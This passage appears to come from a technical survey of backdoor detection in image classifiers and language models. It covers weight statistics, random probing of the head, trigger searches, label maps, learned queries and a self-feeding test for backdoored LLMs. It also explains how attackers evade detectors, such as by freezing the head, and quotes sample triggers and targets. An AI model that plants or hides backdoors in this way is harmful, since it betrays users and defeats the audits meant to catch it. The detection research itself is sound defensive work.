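At first, a row of weights trained to recognize horses, for example, usually barely responds to δ, because δ tends to be at right angles to the features of clean images, as earlier research found. In their paper on HTell, Yu and colleagues explain that training can solve this problem for the attacker in several ways, such as making the whole row w_t larger, adjusting only the weights that respond to δ, or raising the bias b_t.

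The training rule shows why the row often grows. In their paper on DFBScanner, Yu and colleagues derive the gradient for w_t on a triggered image:

(p_t − 1)(h + δ)

where p_t is the probability that the model gives to the target class. Early in training p_t is close to 0, and training moves the weights against the gradient, so each step adds a small multiple of the triggered image's features to w_t. In many networks these features can't be negative, which means that such a step can only push the target's weights up.

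Clean images raise the row of their own class in the same way, but the target class also gets the poisoned images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. An attacker who poisons 10% of the training set, as in most of these experiments, relabels about 5,000 images as the target class, which then has roughly twice as many images as any other. A stealthier attacker who poisons 1% of the images should raise the target class's row by less.

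### Reading the weights

The simplest test, by Fields and colleagues and called DQ in later papers, compares the average weight in each row and flags the model if the largest average passes a threshold. It takes a fraction of a millisecond, but its success depends heavily on the model's architecture. When Yu and colleagues tested it on models with eight different patch triggers, it detected all 72 backdoored GoogLeNet models and none of the 72 backdoored PreactResNet-18 models.

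To see why, Yu and colleagues plotted the last-layer weights of several backdoored models. In some, the target class had clearly higher weights than the other classes. In a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, the target's average weight hardly stood out, but its bias was the largest. In two PreactResNet-18 models, the target's row had a long tail of very low weights, which pulled its average down. A test that checks only for a high average misses these last three models.

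DFBScanner therefore takes 12 measurements of each class's row and bias. They include the average weight, the variance, the bias, the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and how far the row's direction differs from that of the other rows. For each of the 12, DFBScanner adds four measures of how unusual the class is compared with the rest. Two further combinations of weight and bias bring the total to 62 indicators.

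Using all 62 indicators is slower and slightly less accurate than using a good selection, so Yu and colleagues choose a subset for each combination of architecture and dataset. DFBScanner averages the chosen indicators into one score per class, compares the list of scores with the average list from clean models, and flags the model if the two are not similar enough. The class with the highest score is the suspected target.

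DFBScanner had a TPR of 97.17% and an FPR of 0.95% on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, and took about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the TPR was about the same but the FPR rose to 4.19%. The row's length was among the most useful indicators for most architectures.

It did worst on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, where it caught 66% of the backdoored models. That network ends in two fully connected layers, and Yu and colleagues think the backdoor's effect spreads across both, leaving less of it in the last one.

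Yu and colleagues also tried DFBScanner without a calibrated threshold. They mixed a few backdoored models into each group of clean ones and looked for models whose scores differed from the rest. With three backdoored models per group, DFBScanner found 51 of the 54 backdoored models and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. This could suit an auditor who has many models of the same type, as long as most of them are clean.

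### Probing the head with random features

DFBScanner measures the changed weights, while HTell measures their effect. Whichever weights training changes, the model has to predict the target class whenever the trigger is present. Planting a backdoor tends to enlarge or distort the target class's decision region, which is the set of feature values that the head assigns to that class. If a defender feeds random feature values straight into the head, the head should assign an unusually large share of them to the target class.

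Yu and colleagues tested this idea on backdoored GoogLeNet models trained on CIFAR-10. The target class's logit was much higher for random features than for clean images of other classes, and close to its value for real images of the target class.

HTell calls each random list of features a probe. The probes need to cover the range of values that the head normally receives, which the defender estimates from noise images. Architectures fall into two main groups:

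- In networks such as VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, the features are never negative. HTell draws each probe value uniformly between 0 and 1.
- In networks such as EfficientNet and PreactResNet, the features can be positive or negative and are roughly centred on zero. HTell draws values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, where σ is at least a third of the largest value observed. If the largest value is 6, for example, σ is at least 2, so nearly all probe values fall within the observed range or a little beyond it.

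SqueezeNet is an exception. Its features are never negative, but its head averages responses over the whole image, which can smooth out the small differences that uniform probes produce. HTell uses normally distributed probes for this network too.

The head turns each probe into logits, and softmax turns those into probabilities. If p_{n,i} is the probability of class i for probe n, and there are N probes, HTell can summarize the response of each class in two ways:

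mean_i = (1/N) Σ_n p_{n,i}

norm_i = √(Σ_n p_{n,i}²)

The mean measures how strongly the probes favour a class overall. The norm gives extra weight to probes that strongly favour the class, which helps when a backdoor responds only to features in certain directions. Yu and colleagues use the mean for most architectures and the norm for PreactResNet-18.

HTell flags the model if the largest class response exceeds a threshold τ, and reports the class with that response as the target. Yu and colleagues choose τ to maximize the TPR on the calibration models while keeping the FPR below 5%.

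The class means always add up to 1, so a perfectly balanced head with K classes gives each class 1/K. In one experiment the thresholds were 0.179 for a ten-class task and 0.081 for a 43-class task, about 1.8 and 3.5 times the even share, respectively.

### A worked example

Suppose a head has two features and three classes, with these invented weights. The attacker's target is "horse".

| Class | Weights in the clean head | Weights in the backdoored head | Bias in both |
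|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (4, 0) | (6, 0) | 0 |
| Truck | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | 0 |
| Frog | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0.4 |

A picture of a truck has features (0.2, 0.9). The clean head gives it logits of 0.8 for horse, 3.6 for truck and 2.6 for frog, so the answer is "truck". If the trigger adds 0.6 to the first feature, the features become (0.8, 0.9), the clean head's logits become 3.2, 3.6 and 3.8, and the answer is "frog". The trigger changes the answer, but not to the one the attacker wants.

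In the backdoored head, the larger horse row raises the horse logit for the triggered picture from 3.2 to 4.8, so the head classifies the picture as "horse". Without the trigger, the horse logit is only 1.2, and the head still classifies the picture as "truck".

The defender has neither the picture nor the trigger, so they send four probes to each head. For the probe (0.9, 0.3), the clean head's logits for horse, truck and frog are 3.6, 1.2 and 2.8, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.65, 0.06 and 0.29. In the backdoored head, the horse logit is 5.4 and its probability is 0.92. The table lists the probabilities in the same order.

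| Probe | Clean head | Backdoored head |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.65, 0.06, 0.29 | 0.92, 0.01, 0.07 |
| (0.3, 0.9) | 0.06, 0.65, 0.29 | 0.10, 0.62, 0.28 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.23, 0.35, 0.42 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 |
| (0.7, 0.6) | 0.35, 0.23, 0.42 | 0.68, 0.11, 0.21 |
| Mean | 0.32, 0.32, 0.36 | 0.54, 0.25, 0.21 |
| Norm | 0.77, 0.77, 0.73 | 1.23, 0.68, 0.46 |

With a threshold of 0.45 on the mean, the clean head passes because its largest value is 0.36. The backdoored head fails with 0.54, and the defender correctly names "horse" as the target. If the defender tried every possible probe with values between 0 and 1, the clean head would classify 32% of them as "horse" and the backdoored head about 64%.

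Real heads often have 512 or 2,048 features, but the average logits can still be calculated if the head is a single linear layer. Each feature value in a uniform probe averages 1/2, so the average logit of class i is b_i plus half the sum of that class's weights. With 512 features, raising every weight in a class's row by 0.01 raises its average logit by 2.56. Uniform probes therefore detect much the same trace as the average-weight test, along with the bias.

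Normally distributed probes average zero, so the weights don't affect the average logit, which is b_i. But the spread of the logits is σ times the length of the row. A long row produces some very high logits, and the model predicts that class for those probes. A tail of very low weights also makes a row longer, which may explain why HTell works on PreactResNet-18 when the average-weight test fails. With normally distributed probes, HTell detected 98.1% of backdoored PreactResNet-18 models, against 57.1% with uniform probes. On ResNet-18, uniform probes did better, with 99.1% against 81.3%.

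### HTell's results and the frozen head

HTell's main test used 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, trained on image sets ranging from handwritten digits to 200 kinds of object. HTell had a TPR of 99.03% and an FPR of 2.11%, so it missed about 47 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 9 clean ones. It took 12.69 milliseconds per model on a graphics card.

In a smaller test on three sizes of ResNet, HTell detected all 48 backdoored models when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training images, and 43 of 48 when the attacker had poisoned 1%. This fits the expectation that poisoning fewer images leaves a weaker trace.

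In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target, so no single class needs to stand out. For example, the model might classify cat images containing the trigger as dogs, and dog images containing it as frogs. To detect these attacks, Yu and colleagues compare the whole list of class responses with the average list from clean models, much as DFBScanner does with its scores. This version caught 693 of 700 all-to-all models and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean ones, but it can't identify the targets.

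HTell's more serious weakness follows from the margin formula. An attacker can train a clean model, freeze the weights and biases of its head, and then retrain only the backbone on poisoned images. Only δ can then change, so the backbone learns to give triggered images features that the clean head already assigns to the target class. Because the head keeps its clean weights and biases, its response to random probes doesn't change.

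Against this attack, HTell's TPR fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB, a set of 43 types of traffic sign. DFBScanner did about as badly, with 11.7% and 2.5%. The two papers report different effects of the attack on the model's performance. In the DFBScanner experiments, it lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points and the attack success rate by 8 to 9. In the HTell experiments, clean accuracy fell by less than one point and the attack success rate rose slightly. If the HTell figures are more typical, an attacker who knows about these detectors has little reason not to freeze the head.

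The defender can respond by probing an earlier layer. When Yu and colleagues sent probes into the last block of the backbone, the TPR recovered to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 89.3% on GTSRB. The attacker could presumably freeze that block too, though this would leave fewer layers to hide the backdoor in.

### Looking for features that dominate

Some older detectors already inspected more than the head. In *FREEEAGLE*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cut the network near the middle, or around the tenth layer if the network has more than 30 layers. They expect the layers after the cut in a backdoored model to prioritize the trigger's features over those of ordinary images. To do this, the layers must weaken the features of the classes under attack, which should give the target class slightly too much probability even when no trigger is present.

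FreeEagle has no images to test, so it constructs features for each class. It starts with random values at the cut and uses gradients to change them until the later layers assign that class a high probability. It does this twice per class, averages the two results and records the probabilities that the later layers assign to all the other classes.

For example, the features constructed for "dog" might give "cat" a probability of 1% and "truck" a thousandth of that. FreeEagle averages the probability that each class receives from the features of all the others. It then computes

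M = (max − Q3) / (Q3 − Q1)

where max is the largest of these averages, and Q1 and Q3 are their lower and upper quartiles. A large M means that one class receives far more stray probability than the rest.

A low M can also be suspicious. Fu and colleagues found an M of 0.962 for a clean CIFAR-10 model and, as expected, a higher M of 3.681 for a backdoored one. But another backdoored model had an M of only 0.397. Cats and dogs look alike, so "cat" receives a lot of stray probability even in a clean model. A weak backdoor that raises a second class to a similar level makes "cat" stand out less, which lowers M. FreeEagle therefore measures how far M is from a typical clean value, which Fu and colleagues set at 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones.

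In tests on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a 20-class set of photographs, FreeEagle detected 97% to 99% of models with patch triggers that worked on every class. It detected 71% to 89% when the patch worked only on images from certain source classes. False positive rates were 5% or lower. FreeEagle generally did better with more classes, since an outlier is easier to recognize among 43 values than among 10.

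FreeEagle's assumption can fail if each image has its own trigger, because the later layers may not consistently prioritize any one set of features. When Zhang and colleagues tested FreeEagle against such an attack, it detected 98% of the backdoored traffic-sign models but only 18% of the digit models.

BARBIE, Zhang and colleagues' own detector, makes features from two classes compete. Let v_b and v_k be features that the model assigns to classes b and k. The relative competition score from b to k is the smallest share β for which the model assigns the mixture

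(1 − β)v_b + βv_k

to class k. If a mixture of horse and truck features must be 80% truck before the model answers "truck", the score from horse to truck is 0.8, and the horse features dominate.

Zhang and colleagues first measured these scores with real images, using triggered images for the target class. For an ordinary backdoor, the target's average score was 0.65, while the averages they report for a clean model were 0.52 and 0.44. For a backdoor that uses a different trigger for each image, the target's average was 0.17, because features that carry one image's trigger have little effect on other images. BARBIE therefore treats both unusually high and unusually low scores as suspicious, so it can detect backdoors that don't make the target class dominant.

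To inspect a model without images, BARBIE constructs two sets of features for each class. The first makes the class as likely as possible. The second also lowers the scores of all other classes, which should bring out any trigger features that the model associates with the target class. BARBIE then mixes the two sets, computes scores for every pair of classes, and checks whether the scores and their distribution fall within the range found in clean models.

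Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE on four datasets, using a different architecture for each. It detected at least 91% of backdoored models when a shared trigger worked on every class and at least 84% when it worked only on certain classes, with false positive rates between 0.29% and 3.65%. BARBIE learned its normal range from about 60 clean models per dataset and needed no backdoored ones.

That range is also BARBIE's main weakness. If other clean models vary more than those 60, BARBIE will flag them. Its FPR was 59% on HTell's benchmark, where the clean models started from many different random weights. Zhang and colleagues' main tests used only one architecture per dataset, so they couldn't show whether a range learned on one architecture works on another.

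### Searching for images

Other detectors run the whole network and search for a suspicious image. DF-TND (2020) starts with noise images and changes them to test how easily the model assigns them to each class. Like Neural Cleanse, it relies on the target class being easier to reach than the others. Fu and colleagues found that it detected 76% of patch backdoors in a large network, ResNet-50, but none in VGG-16 models trained on CIFAR-10. They concluded that it works poorly on small models.

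MM-BD measures the largest margin by which a model can score each class above all the others. It assumes that a backdoor gives the target class an abnormally large margin, whatever the trigger looks like. Most of its experiments used a few familiar architectures, such as ResNet, VGG and MobileNet.

The size of the lead depends on the trigger. In the HTell paper's patch experiments on CIFAR-10, MM-BD caught every backdoored model with one patch on four of the five architectures, but only 4 of 20 models with another patch. It also caught only 5 of 88 models with patches designed to evade detection. The designers of competing detectors ran these tests of DF-TND and MM-BD, so neither method was tuned by its own designers. Still, the results show that a trigger can work reliably without giving its target class an unusually large lead.

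Another problem with searching all possible images is that the search can find an adversarial example instead of a planted trigger. Clean models are vulnerable to adversarial examples too, so finding one is weak evidence of a backdoor.

In 2025, Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues tried to avoid this in *DISTIL* by using a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. They used one already trained on about 64 million images. DISTIL starts with pure noise, which the diffusion model removes over 50 steps. At each step, DISTIL uses the suspect model's gradients to shift the image towards patterns that raise the probability of a possible target class and lower that of a source class.

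DISTIL also adds random noise at every step, which should disrupt fragile adversarial patterns but not a real trigger. If the suspect model assigns the finished pattern to the target class with high enough probability, for example 95%, DISTIL keeps it as a candidate trigger. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

To test a candidate, DISTIL adds it to pictures from the source class and computes the average of

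p_target − p_source

which is close to 1 if the pattern reliably turns one class into the other. The model's suspicion score is the highest value for any pair of classes. This last step uses real pictures that the defender has set aside, so only the reconstruction of the trigger is data-free.

Checking every pair is also slow, since a 200-class model has 39,800 pairs of source and target classes. A faster version checks only the most dissimilar source for each target, which leaves 200 searches. The idea is that a pattern strong enough to turn a class into a very different one is more likely to be a planted trigger. This version was about 2 to 6 percentage points less accurate than checking every pair.

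DISTIL correctly classified an average of 88.5% of models in BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models covering several architectures and 11 attacks. On six rounds of image classifiers from the TrojAI programme, it averaged 81.4%. When Mirzaei and colleagues searched the pixels directly instead of using a diffusion model, accuracy on the last of these rounds fell from 80.4% to 57.4%. Leaving out the added noise had a much smaller effect.

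These results support limiting the search to plausible images, but the limit can also reduce accuracy. On three of the six TrojAI rounds, an older method called K-Arm, which searches pixels directly, was more accurate than DISTIL. Mirzaei and colleagues note that these rounds mainly use simple patch triggers. A diffusion model trained to produce realistic pictures may have no advantage when the trigger is a plain coloured shape, and it could miss a trigger that looks unlike anything it can generate.

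### Shuffling the channels

A defender can damage the network slightly and see which class reacts differently, instead of searching for a trigger. Layers in an image network produce small maps, called channels, that each respond to a different pattern. Cai, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Randomized Channel Shuffling* (2022) that a model stores a trigger in only a few channels but spreads the features of ordinary images across many. In one backdoored model, they found that triggered images strongly activated only one channel in the second-to-last layer.

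One detector randomly reorders the channels that enter the last few layers, so that each set of weights receives the wrong inputs. A clean image activates many channels, so some may still reach useful weights. If a trigger depends on a single channel and that channel reaches the wrong weights, no other channel can compensate.

The defender runs the training images through the original and shuffled networks and measures how far each image's final features move. For each class, they calculate how much this movement varies between images and how that variation changes as more layers are shuffled. The target class should produce an unusual curve, partly because it contains both clean and poisoned images. The defender identifies that class with the same median-based outlier test as Neural Cleanse.

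Cai and colleagues trained 25 backdoored and 25 clean models for each of seven combinations of architecture, dataset and attack. The detector's AUC ranged from 0.88 to 1. At the best threshold for each combination, it correctly classified 330 of the 350 models, although a real defender wouldn't know these thresholds in advance.

The method needs the suspect training set, including any poisoned images, so it is not data-free. It suits someone who has trained a model on data from an untrusted source, but not someone who has only downloaded a model. It does not need images that the defender knows to be clean.

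The method would fail if an attacker spread the trigger's features across many channels. It also needs most classes to be normal. With two target classes out of ten, the AUC was 0.978, but with five it fell to 0.770 because the curves of the target classes were no longer outliers.

### Beyond image classifiers

These detectors look for a suspicious class, so they are hard to apply to models with other kinds of output. An object detector, for instance, has to find objects in a picture as well as name them. Mirzaei and colleagues adapted DISTIL to object detectors by searching for patterns that also move the predicted boxes around objects. Its accuracy was 63.7%, better than the next-best method's 54.3% but far below its results on classifiers. Yu and colleagues found that clean and backdoored object detectors also respond differently to random noise, but they left designing a working backdoor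 detector to future work.

A language model's last layer has a row of weights for each token, a word or word fragment that the model can write next. There are usually tens of thousands of tokens. A backdoor that makes the model produce one particular word could enlarge that word's row. But a backdoor that makes it write insecure code could involve many ordinary tokens, none of which has to become more likely in general, so a detector that looks for one unusual row could easily miss it. Size is another difficulty, since the TrojAI teams found that weight statistics worked much less well on large models.

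Instead of choosing a trace in advance, a defender can train a classifier on examples of clean and backdoored models and let it learn the differences. Yu and colleagues describe PEFTGuard (2025) as a detector of this kind in the DFBScanner paper. It inspects models after parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a common way to adapt a large language model by training only a small number of weights. The defender doesn't have to guess which weights a backdoor will change, but the classifier may miss a backdoor that changes them in a way none of its examples did.

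## Detectors that see only the model's outputs

An attacker who freezes a model's head can evade a detector that examines the head, but the trigger still has to work. A defender who can only send inputs and read outputs can therefore search for the trigger, a change to the input that makes the model assign almost every image to one class. Other output-only detectors look for side effects of a backdoor in the model's responses to clean images or specially made inputs.

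### Searching for a trigger without gradients

Neural Cleanse uses gradients to improve a candidate trigger. Without gradients, a defender can make a small random change to the candidate, send the result to the model and keep the change if the trigger works better. This procedure, called hill climbing, stops when no small change helps, even if a much better trigger exists.

According to Popovic and colleagues, two detectors from 2021, B3D and AEVA, search this way. Both construct a patch for each class and, like Neural Cleanse, flag the model if one patch is far smaller than the rest. That comparison fails in an all-to-all attack, where many classes have a small patch. When Popovic and colleagues tested both detectors on models with a warping trigger, AEVA did little better than guessing, and B3D beat guessing only on handwritten digits.

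DeBackdoor, Popovic and colleagues' detector, starts from a list of general trigger types, such as patches, faint overlays, colour filters and warps. Each type determines what the search can vary, such as the position, size, shape and pattern of a patch.

The defender starts with a random trigger and 32 clean images, then improves the trigger by simulated annealing, which always keeps a change that helps and sometimes keeps one that hurts. The chance of keeping a harmful change starts close to 1 and falls towards 0, so the search explores widely before it settles. It can therefore move on from a trigger that no single change improves, where hill climbing would stop. Simulated annealing provably finds the best solution if it runs for long enough, but a defender can't know whether the 10,000 steps that Popovic and colleagues use are enough for a given model.

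The defender repeats the search for every class and flags the model if any trigger scores above 95%. DeBackdoor scores each trigger by its own success instead of comparing trigger sizes, so it still works when several classes have triggers. To find a backdoor that affects only images from some classes, the defender runs the search on images from one source class at a time.

### Why the search needs probabilities

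The obvious score for a candidate trigger is its attack success rate. With 32 images, this rate can take only 33 values, and it stays at zero until the trigger changes at least one label, so most small improvements to the trigger don't change the rate.

DeBackdoor uses a smoothed version. For each image x with the trigger added, written x′, it first computes the target class's lead over its strongest rival:

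δ(x) = p_t(x′) − max p_i(x′), taking the maximum over all classes i except t

It then averages the following quantity over the images:

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ(x)))

This value is close to 0 when the target is far behind its rival, 0.5 when the two are level, and close to 1 when the target is far ahead. The number λ determines how sharply the value rises. With a very large λ, the average equals the ordinary success rate.

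The table shows four invented candidates, each slightly better than the last, on a picture of a truck. The target is "horse" and λ is 10.

| Candidate | Horse | Truck | Lead δ | Predicted label | Ordinary score | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | −0.75 | Truck | 0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | −0.30 | Truck | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 45% | 50% | −0.05 | Truck | 0 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 55% | 40% | 0.15 | Horse | 1 | 0.82 |

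A defender who sees only labels can't tell the first three candidates apart, but the smoothed score rises at every step.

A detector that sees the model's output probabilities can need far fewer queries than one that sees only labels. Suppose a backdoor responds only to one exact black-and-white patch of 5 × 5 pixels, and the defender already knows its position. With labels alone, every wrong patch gives the same result, so the defender may have to try all 2²⁵ patterns, about 34 million. If the defender sees probabilities and each correct pixel raises the target class's probability a little, the defender can flip the 25 pixels one at a time, keep the flips that help, and find the patch after 25 flips.

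Real backdoors usually respond to more than the attacker's exact trigger. Popovic and colleagues found that the patches they recovered often looked nothing like the attacker's, yet worked better. Labels therefore give a search some guidance, but detection became much less accurate when the researchers increased λ, which brought the smoothed score closer to the ordinary one. They think this partly explains why DeBackdoor did better than B3D and AEVA.

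Anyone who repeats the experiments should be careful with λ. Popovic and colleagues recommend 0.6 and define δ as a difference in probabilities, which can't exceed 1. The smoothed score then can't exceed 65%, yet they report scores above 99%. Such scores would be possible if δ were a difference in logits, which has no upper limit. A defender who sees only probabilities could still compute that difference, as with the class leads in MM-BD.

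### What DeBackdoor found and what it costs

Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on about 2,000 models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition. The backdoored models started as clean ones and were trained with a penalty for differing statistically from clean models, which makes it harder to detect backdoors from the weights. DeBackdoor had an AUC of 1 for overlays on all four datasets and for patches on three. On the fourth, handwritten digits, its AUC for patches was 0.9, because some patches covered 10 × 10 pixels of a 28 × 28 image and could turn one digit into another even in a clean model.

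DeBackdoor outperformed all 39 competition entries, the best of which was a classifier trained on the weights of 1,000 models. In most of a second set of tests, it also matched or beat older detectors that use model internals. However, on traffic-sign models whose colour-filter trigger affected only one source class, it caught 74% of backdoored models, while FreeEagle caught 84%.

In these tests, the defender had a good idea of what to look for. For example, Popovic and colleagues searched for the warping attack using the same range of warp settings they had used to create the backdoors. They compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which can miss a threat that isn't on its list.

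An approximate template can still work. The LIRA attack generates a different, nearly invisible noise pattern for each image, but models trained with it also responded to a single fixed pattern that the attacker hadn't planned. DeBackdoor found such patterns and ranked every LIRA model above every clean one. However, the backdoored models' average scores were below 95% in four of six settings and as low as 59%, so many would have passed as clean under the usual threshold. Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when the template is only approximate, but the defender would have to know that it is.

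With 32 images and 10,000 steps, the search also needs 320,000 queries for each class, or 3.2 million for a ten-class model and nearly 14 million for a 43-class model. Someone who runs the model on their own graphics card can manage this, since a patch search took about a minute per class on the larger networks. The search is unrealistic for a customer who pays for each query or has a daily limit.

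### Mapping the predicted labels

Model X-ray (Su et al.) avoids the problem of labels by sending inputs that the defender chooses in advance. It doesn't search, so it doesn't need feedback about which change to try next.

Three clean images, for example of a frog, a ship and a dog, define a plane in the space of all possible images. Each point on the plane is a mixture of the three. Model X-ray lays a grid of 100 by 100 points over an area of the plane that extends well beyond the three images. It records the label that the model gives to each point and colours the points by label to produce a map.

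In a clean model, the classes of the three original images usually cover a sizable part of the map. In most backdoored models, these areas are smaller and the target class surrounds them. Su and colleagues attribute this to the shortcut that Neural Cleanse searches for.

Two numbers summarize the map. One is the share of the map that belongs to the classes of the three original images. The other is the Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly the classes share the map:

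RE = (1 / (1 − α)) log Σ p_m^α

Here p_m is the share of class m, and α is 10, which is large enough that the entropy depends almost entirely on the largest class. A low entropy means that one class dominates.

A clean model's map might be 40% bird, 25% cat, 15% frog, 10% ship and 10% dog. The three original classes cover 35%, and the entropy is 1.02. A backdoored model's map might be 85% airplane, 5% bird, 5% frog, 3% ship and 2% dog. The original classes cover 10%, and the entropy is 0.18. For CIFAR-10 models, Su and colleagues set thresholds of 18.4% for the original classes' share and 0.873 for the entropy. The second model falls below both, so either measure would flag it. Its largest class, airplane, is the suspected target.

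The defender averages the results over 20 maps, which takes 60 clean images and 200,000 queries. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of classes, and inspecting a CIFAR-10 model took about 37 seconds.

Su and colleagues tested Model X-ray on 640 models, covering seven attacks and four combinations of architecture and dataset. When the score was the share of the three original classes, the average AUC ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 across the four combinations. The lowest individual AUC was 0.747, for an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours in CIFAR-10 images.

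To classify models from their scores, Su and colleagues estimated a separate threshold for each dataset from a small set of models whose status they knew. The method assumes that a backdoor shrinks the original areas. For a warping attack called WaNet, those areas were larger than in clean models, perhaps because the attack makes the model more stable on clean images. A detector that flags only small areas would miss this attack. Blended triggers could evade the entropy measure, and an all-to-all attack lowered its AUC to 0.423, worse than guessing.

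A point far outside the three images can also have pixel values that no real image has. If a pixel's brightness is 0.1 in one image and 0.9 in another, going past the second image by five times that difference gives 4.9, above the normal maximum of 1. A defender who runs the model locally can send these values, but a service that accepts only ordinary image files would cut them off at the maximum, which would change the map.

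### Learning which questions to ask

A defender with many shadow models can let them determine which inputs reveal a backdoor. Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP), published in 2020, and MNTD, published in 2021, both work this way:

1. The defender trains a collection of clean and backdoored shadow models. The backdoored ones should have varied triggers and target classes, so that the detector doesn't learn to recognize just one attack.
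2. The defender creates a short list of queries, which start as random noise, and sends them to every shadow model.
3. A small classifier receives each model's outputs, joined into one long list of numbers, and predicts whether the model has a backdoor. With ten queries and ten classes, it receives 100 numbers.
4. The defender uses the classifier's mistakes to adjust both the classifier and the queries, and repeats the process until the predictions stop improving.
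5. The defender fixes the queries and the classifier, sends the same queries to the suspect model, and reads the classifier's verdict.

In mathematical terms, training minimizes

Σ_i loss(g(f_i(q₁), …, f_i(q_M)), c_i)

where f_i is shadow model i, q₁ to q_M are the queries, g is the classifier, and c_i is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. The defender changes g and the queries but not the shadow models. Adjusting the queries requires gradients through the shadow models, which is possible because the defender owns them. The suspect model only has to return scores for each class.

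The finished queries usually don't look like anything recognizable. Clean and backdoored shadow models respond differently to them, and the defender doesn't need to know why. This makes learned queries useful against triggers that nobody has described in a template, as long as the suspect model responds like the shadow models. They can fail if the suspect model has an architecture that none of the shadow models had.

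Almost all of MNTD's computation happens during preparation. Su and colleagues used 1,024 clean and 1,024 backdoored shadow models, and preparation took 12 to 20 hours per dataset. Inspecting a CIFAR-10 model then took 0.06 seconds. MNTD's total computing time would fall below Model X-ray's after about 1,200 inspections.

MNTD's speed was of little use in these tests because its average AUC was only 0.53 to 0.60. Su and colleagues attribute the low AUC to differences between the attacks on the shadow models and those on the suspect models. Popovic and colleagues give the same reason for MNTD's weaker results in the Trojan Detection Challenge. Lack of data may also have contributed, since Su and colleagues gave MNTD only 5% of the clean data, while Yang and colleagues gave the defender 45% in their tests of ArcGen.

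### Language models have no list of targets

A language model generates text, so a defender can't test its possible targets one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token targets.

BAIT, a detector from 2025, reconstructs the target instead of the trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) explains how it works. Training a model to produce a fixed target also teaches it which token follows which in that target, and the model partly retains this association when the trigger is absent. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a target. It places the token after a range of harmless prompts and looks for a next token that the model strongly favours across all of them. If it finds one, it adds that token to the candidate target and continues.

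For example, if the target is "transfer all funds tonight", the word "transfer" might be followed by "all funds tonight" with unusually high probability even after a question about cooking. In a clean model, the continuation should depend more on the prompt. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models with eight architectures. It needs token probabilities, which many services don't provide, and an attacker can weaken the link between the target's words by training the model on harmless responses that contain parts of the target.

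ICLScan, another recent detector, needs only 10 to 20 queries. The defender puts examples in the prompt, most of them normal and a few demonstrating a new trigger. A backdoored model picks up the new trigger more readily than a clean one, apparently because it has already learned to link a signal with an unusual response. Hasan and Hossain cite near-perfect results for this method, but the defender has to know in advance what kind of harmful response the attacker wants.

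### Feeding a model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain designed a test, self-feeding, to need neither probabilities nor knowledge of the target. It sends the model an ordinary prompt, then uses each response as the next prompt, without including the earlier conversation. They hope the text will drift towards the fine-tuning data, which includes the attacker's triggers.

Hasan and Hossain fine-tuned six open-weight models on 2,000 examples, of which 1,600 were backdoor examples. The triggers were suspicious requests such as "show my login credentials", and the backdoor response was the name of one of 11 kinds of attack. They tested the models on 20 everyday prompts, including requests for a joke and a coffee recipe, running each chain for up to ten steps and checking for backdoor responses by keyword. For comparison, they sent each original prompt ten times without feeding anything back.

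| Model | Parameters | Chains that reached a backdoor, out of 20 | Steps at which this happened | False alarms on the clean version, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 3 billion | 4 | 4 to 7 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 | 1 to 9 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 10 | 2 to 9 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0 | None | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 | 2 | 0 |

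Self-feeding triggered a backdoor in 23 of 120 chains (19%), across five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt worked for only one combination of model and prompt, Mistral with "I lost my credentials can you help", a prompt that resembles a trigger.

Hasan and Hossain argue that the result for each model matters more than the result for each chain, since one successful chain is enough to flag a model. If each chain independently has a 5% chance of success, 20 chains have a 64% chance of at least one success. But running more chains also raises the chance of a false alarm on a clean model. Self-feeding flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. The 92% precision they report is the share of flagged chains, not flagged models, that were correct.

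Both false alarms came from the clean Llama model, which used the word "surveillance" in harmless text about artificial intelligence. The only detection on the backdoored Llama model was also in the surveillance category, and its chain began with "What is AI?" Hasan and Hossain count it as genuine, but it could be another false alarm caused by harmless wording.

Stopping every chain after four steps would have kept all five detections, removed both false alarms and reduced the maximum number of queries from 200 to 80. However, Hasan and Hossain chose this limit after seeing the results. Under this limit, the detections of Granite, Llama and Phi-4 would each depend on a single chain.

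The text of the chains suggests why self-feeding worked. Mistral's chain about the Python programming language turned into a series of offers to help. At step 8, the model wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", which triggered the backdoor at step 9. The model had in effect written a user's message, and since 80% of the user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers, such a message was likely to be a trigger.

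A realistic attacker would poison perhaps 1% to 3% of the examples, and Hasan and Hossain acknowledge that self-feeding might be much less effective at that level. The backdoors were also unusually easy to recognize. A keyword check can find the name of an attack in a response, but it would probably miss a subtle flaw in otherwise normal code. The study shows that a model's outputs can sometimes reveal its triggers, but under conditions that strongly favour the defender.

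### Checking each answer with another model

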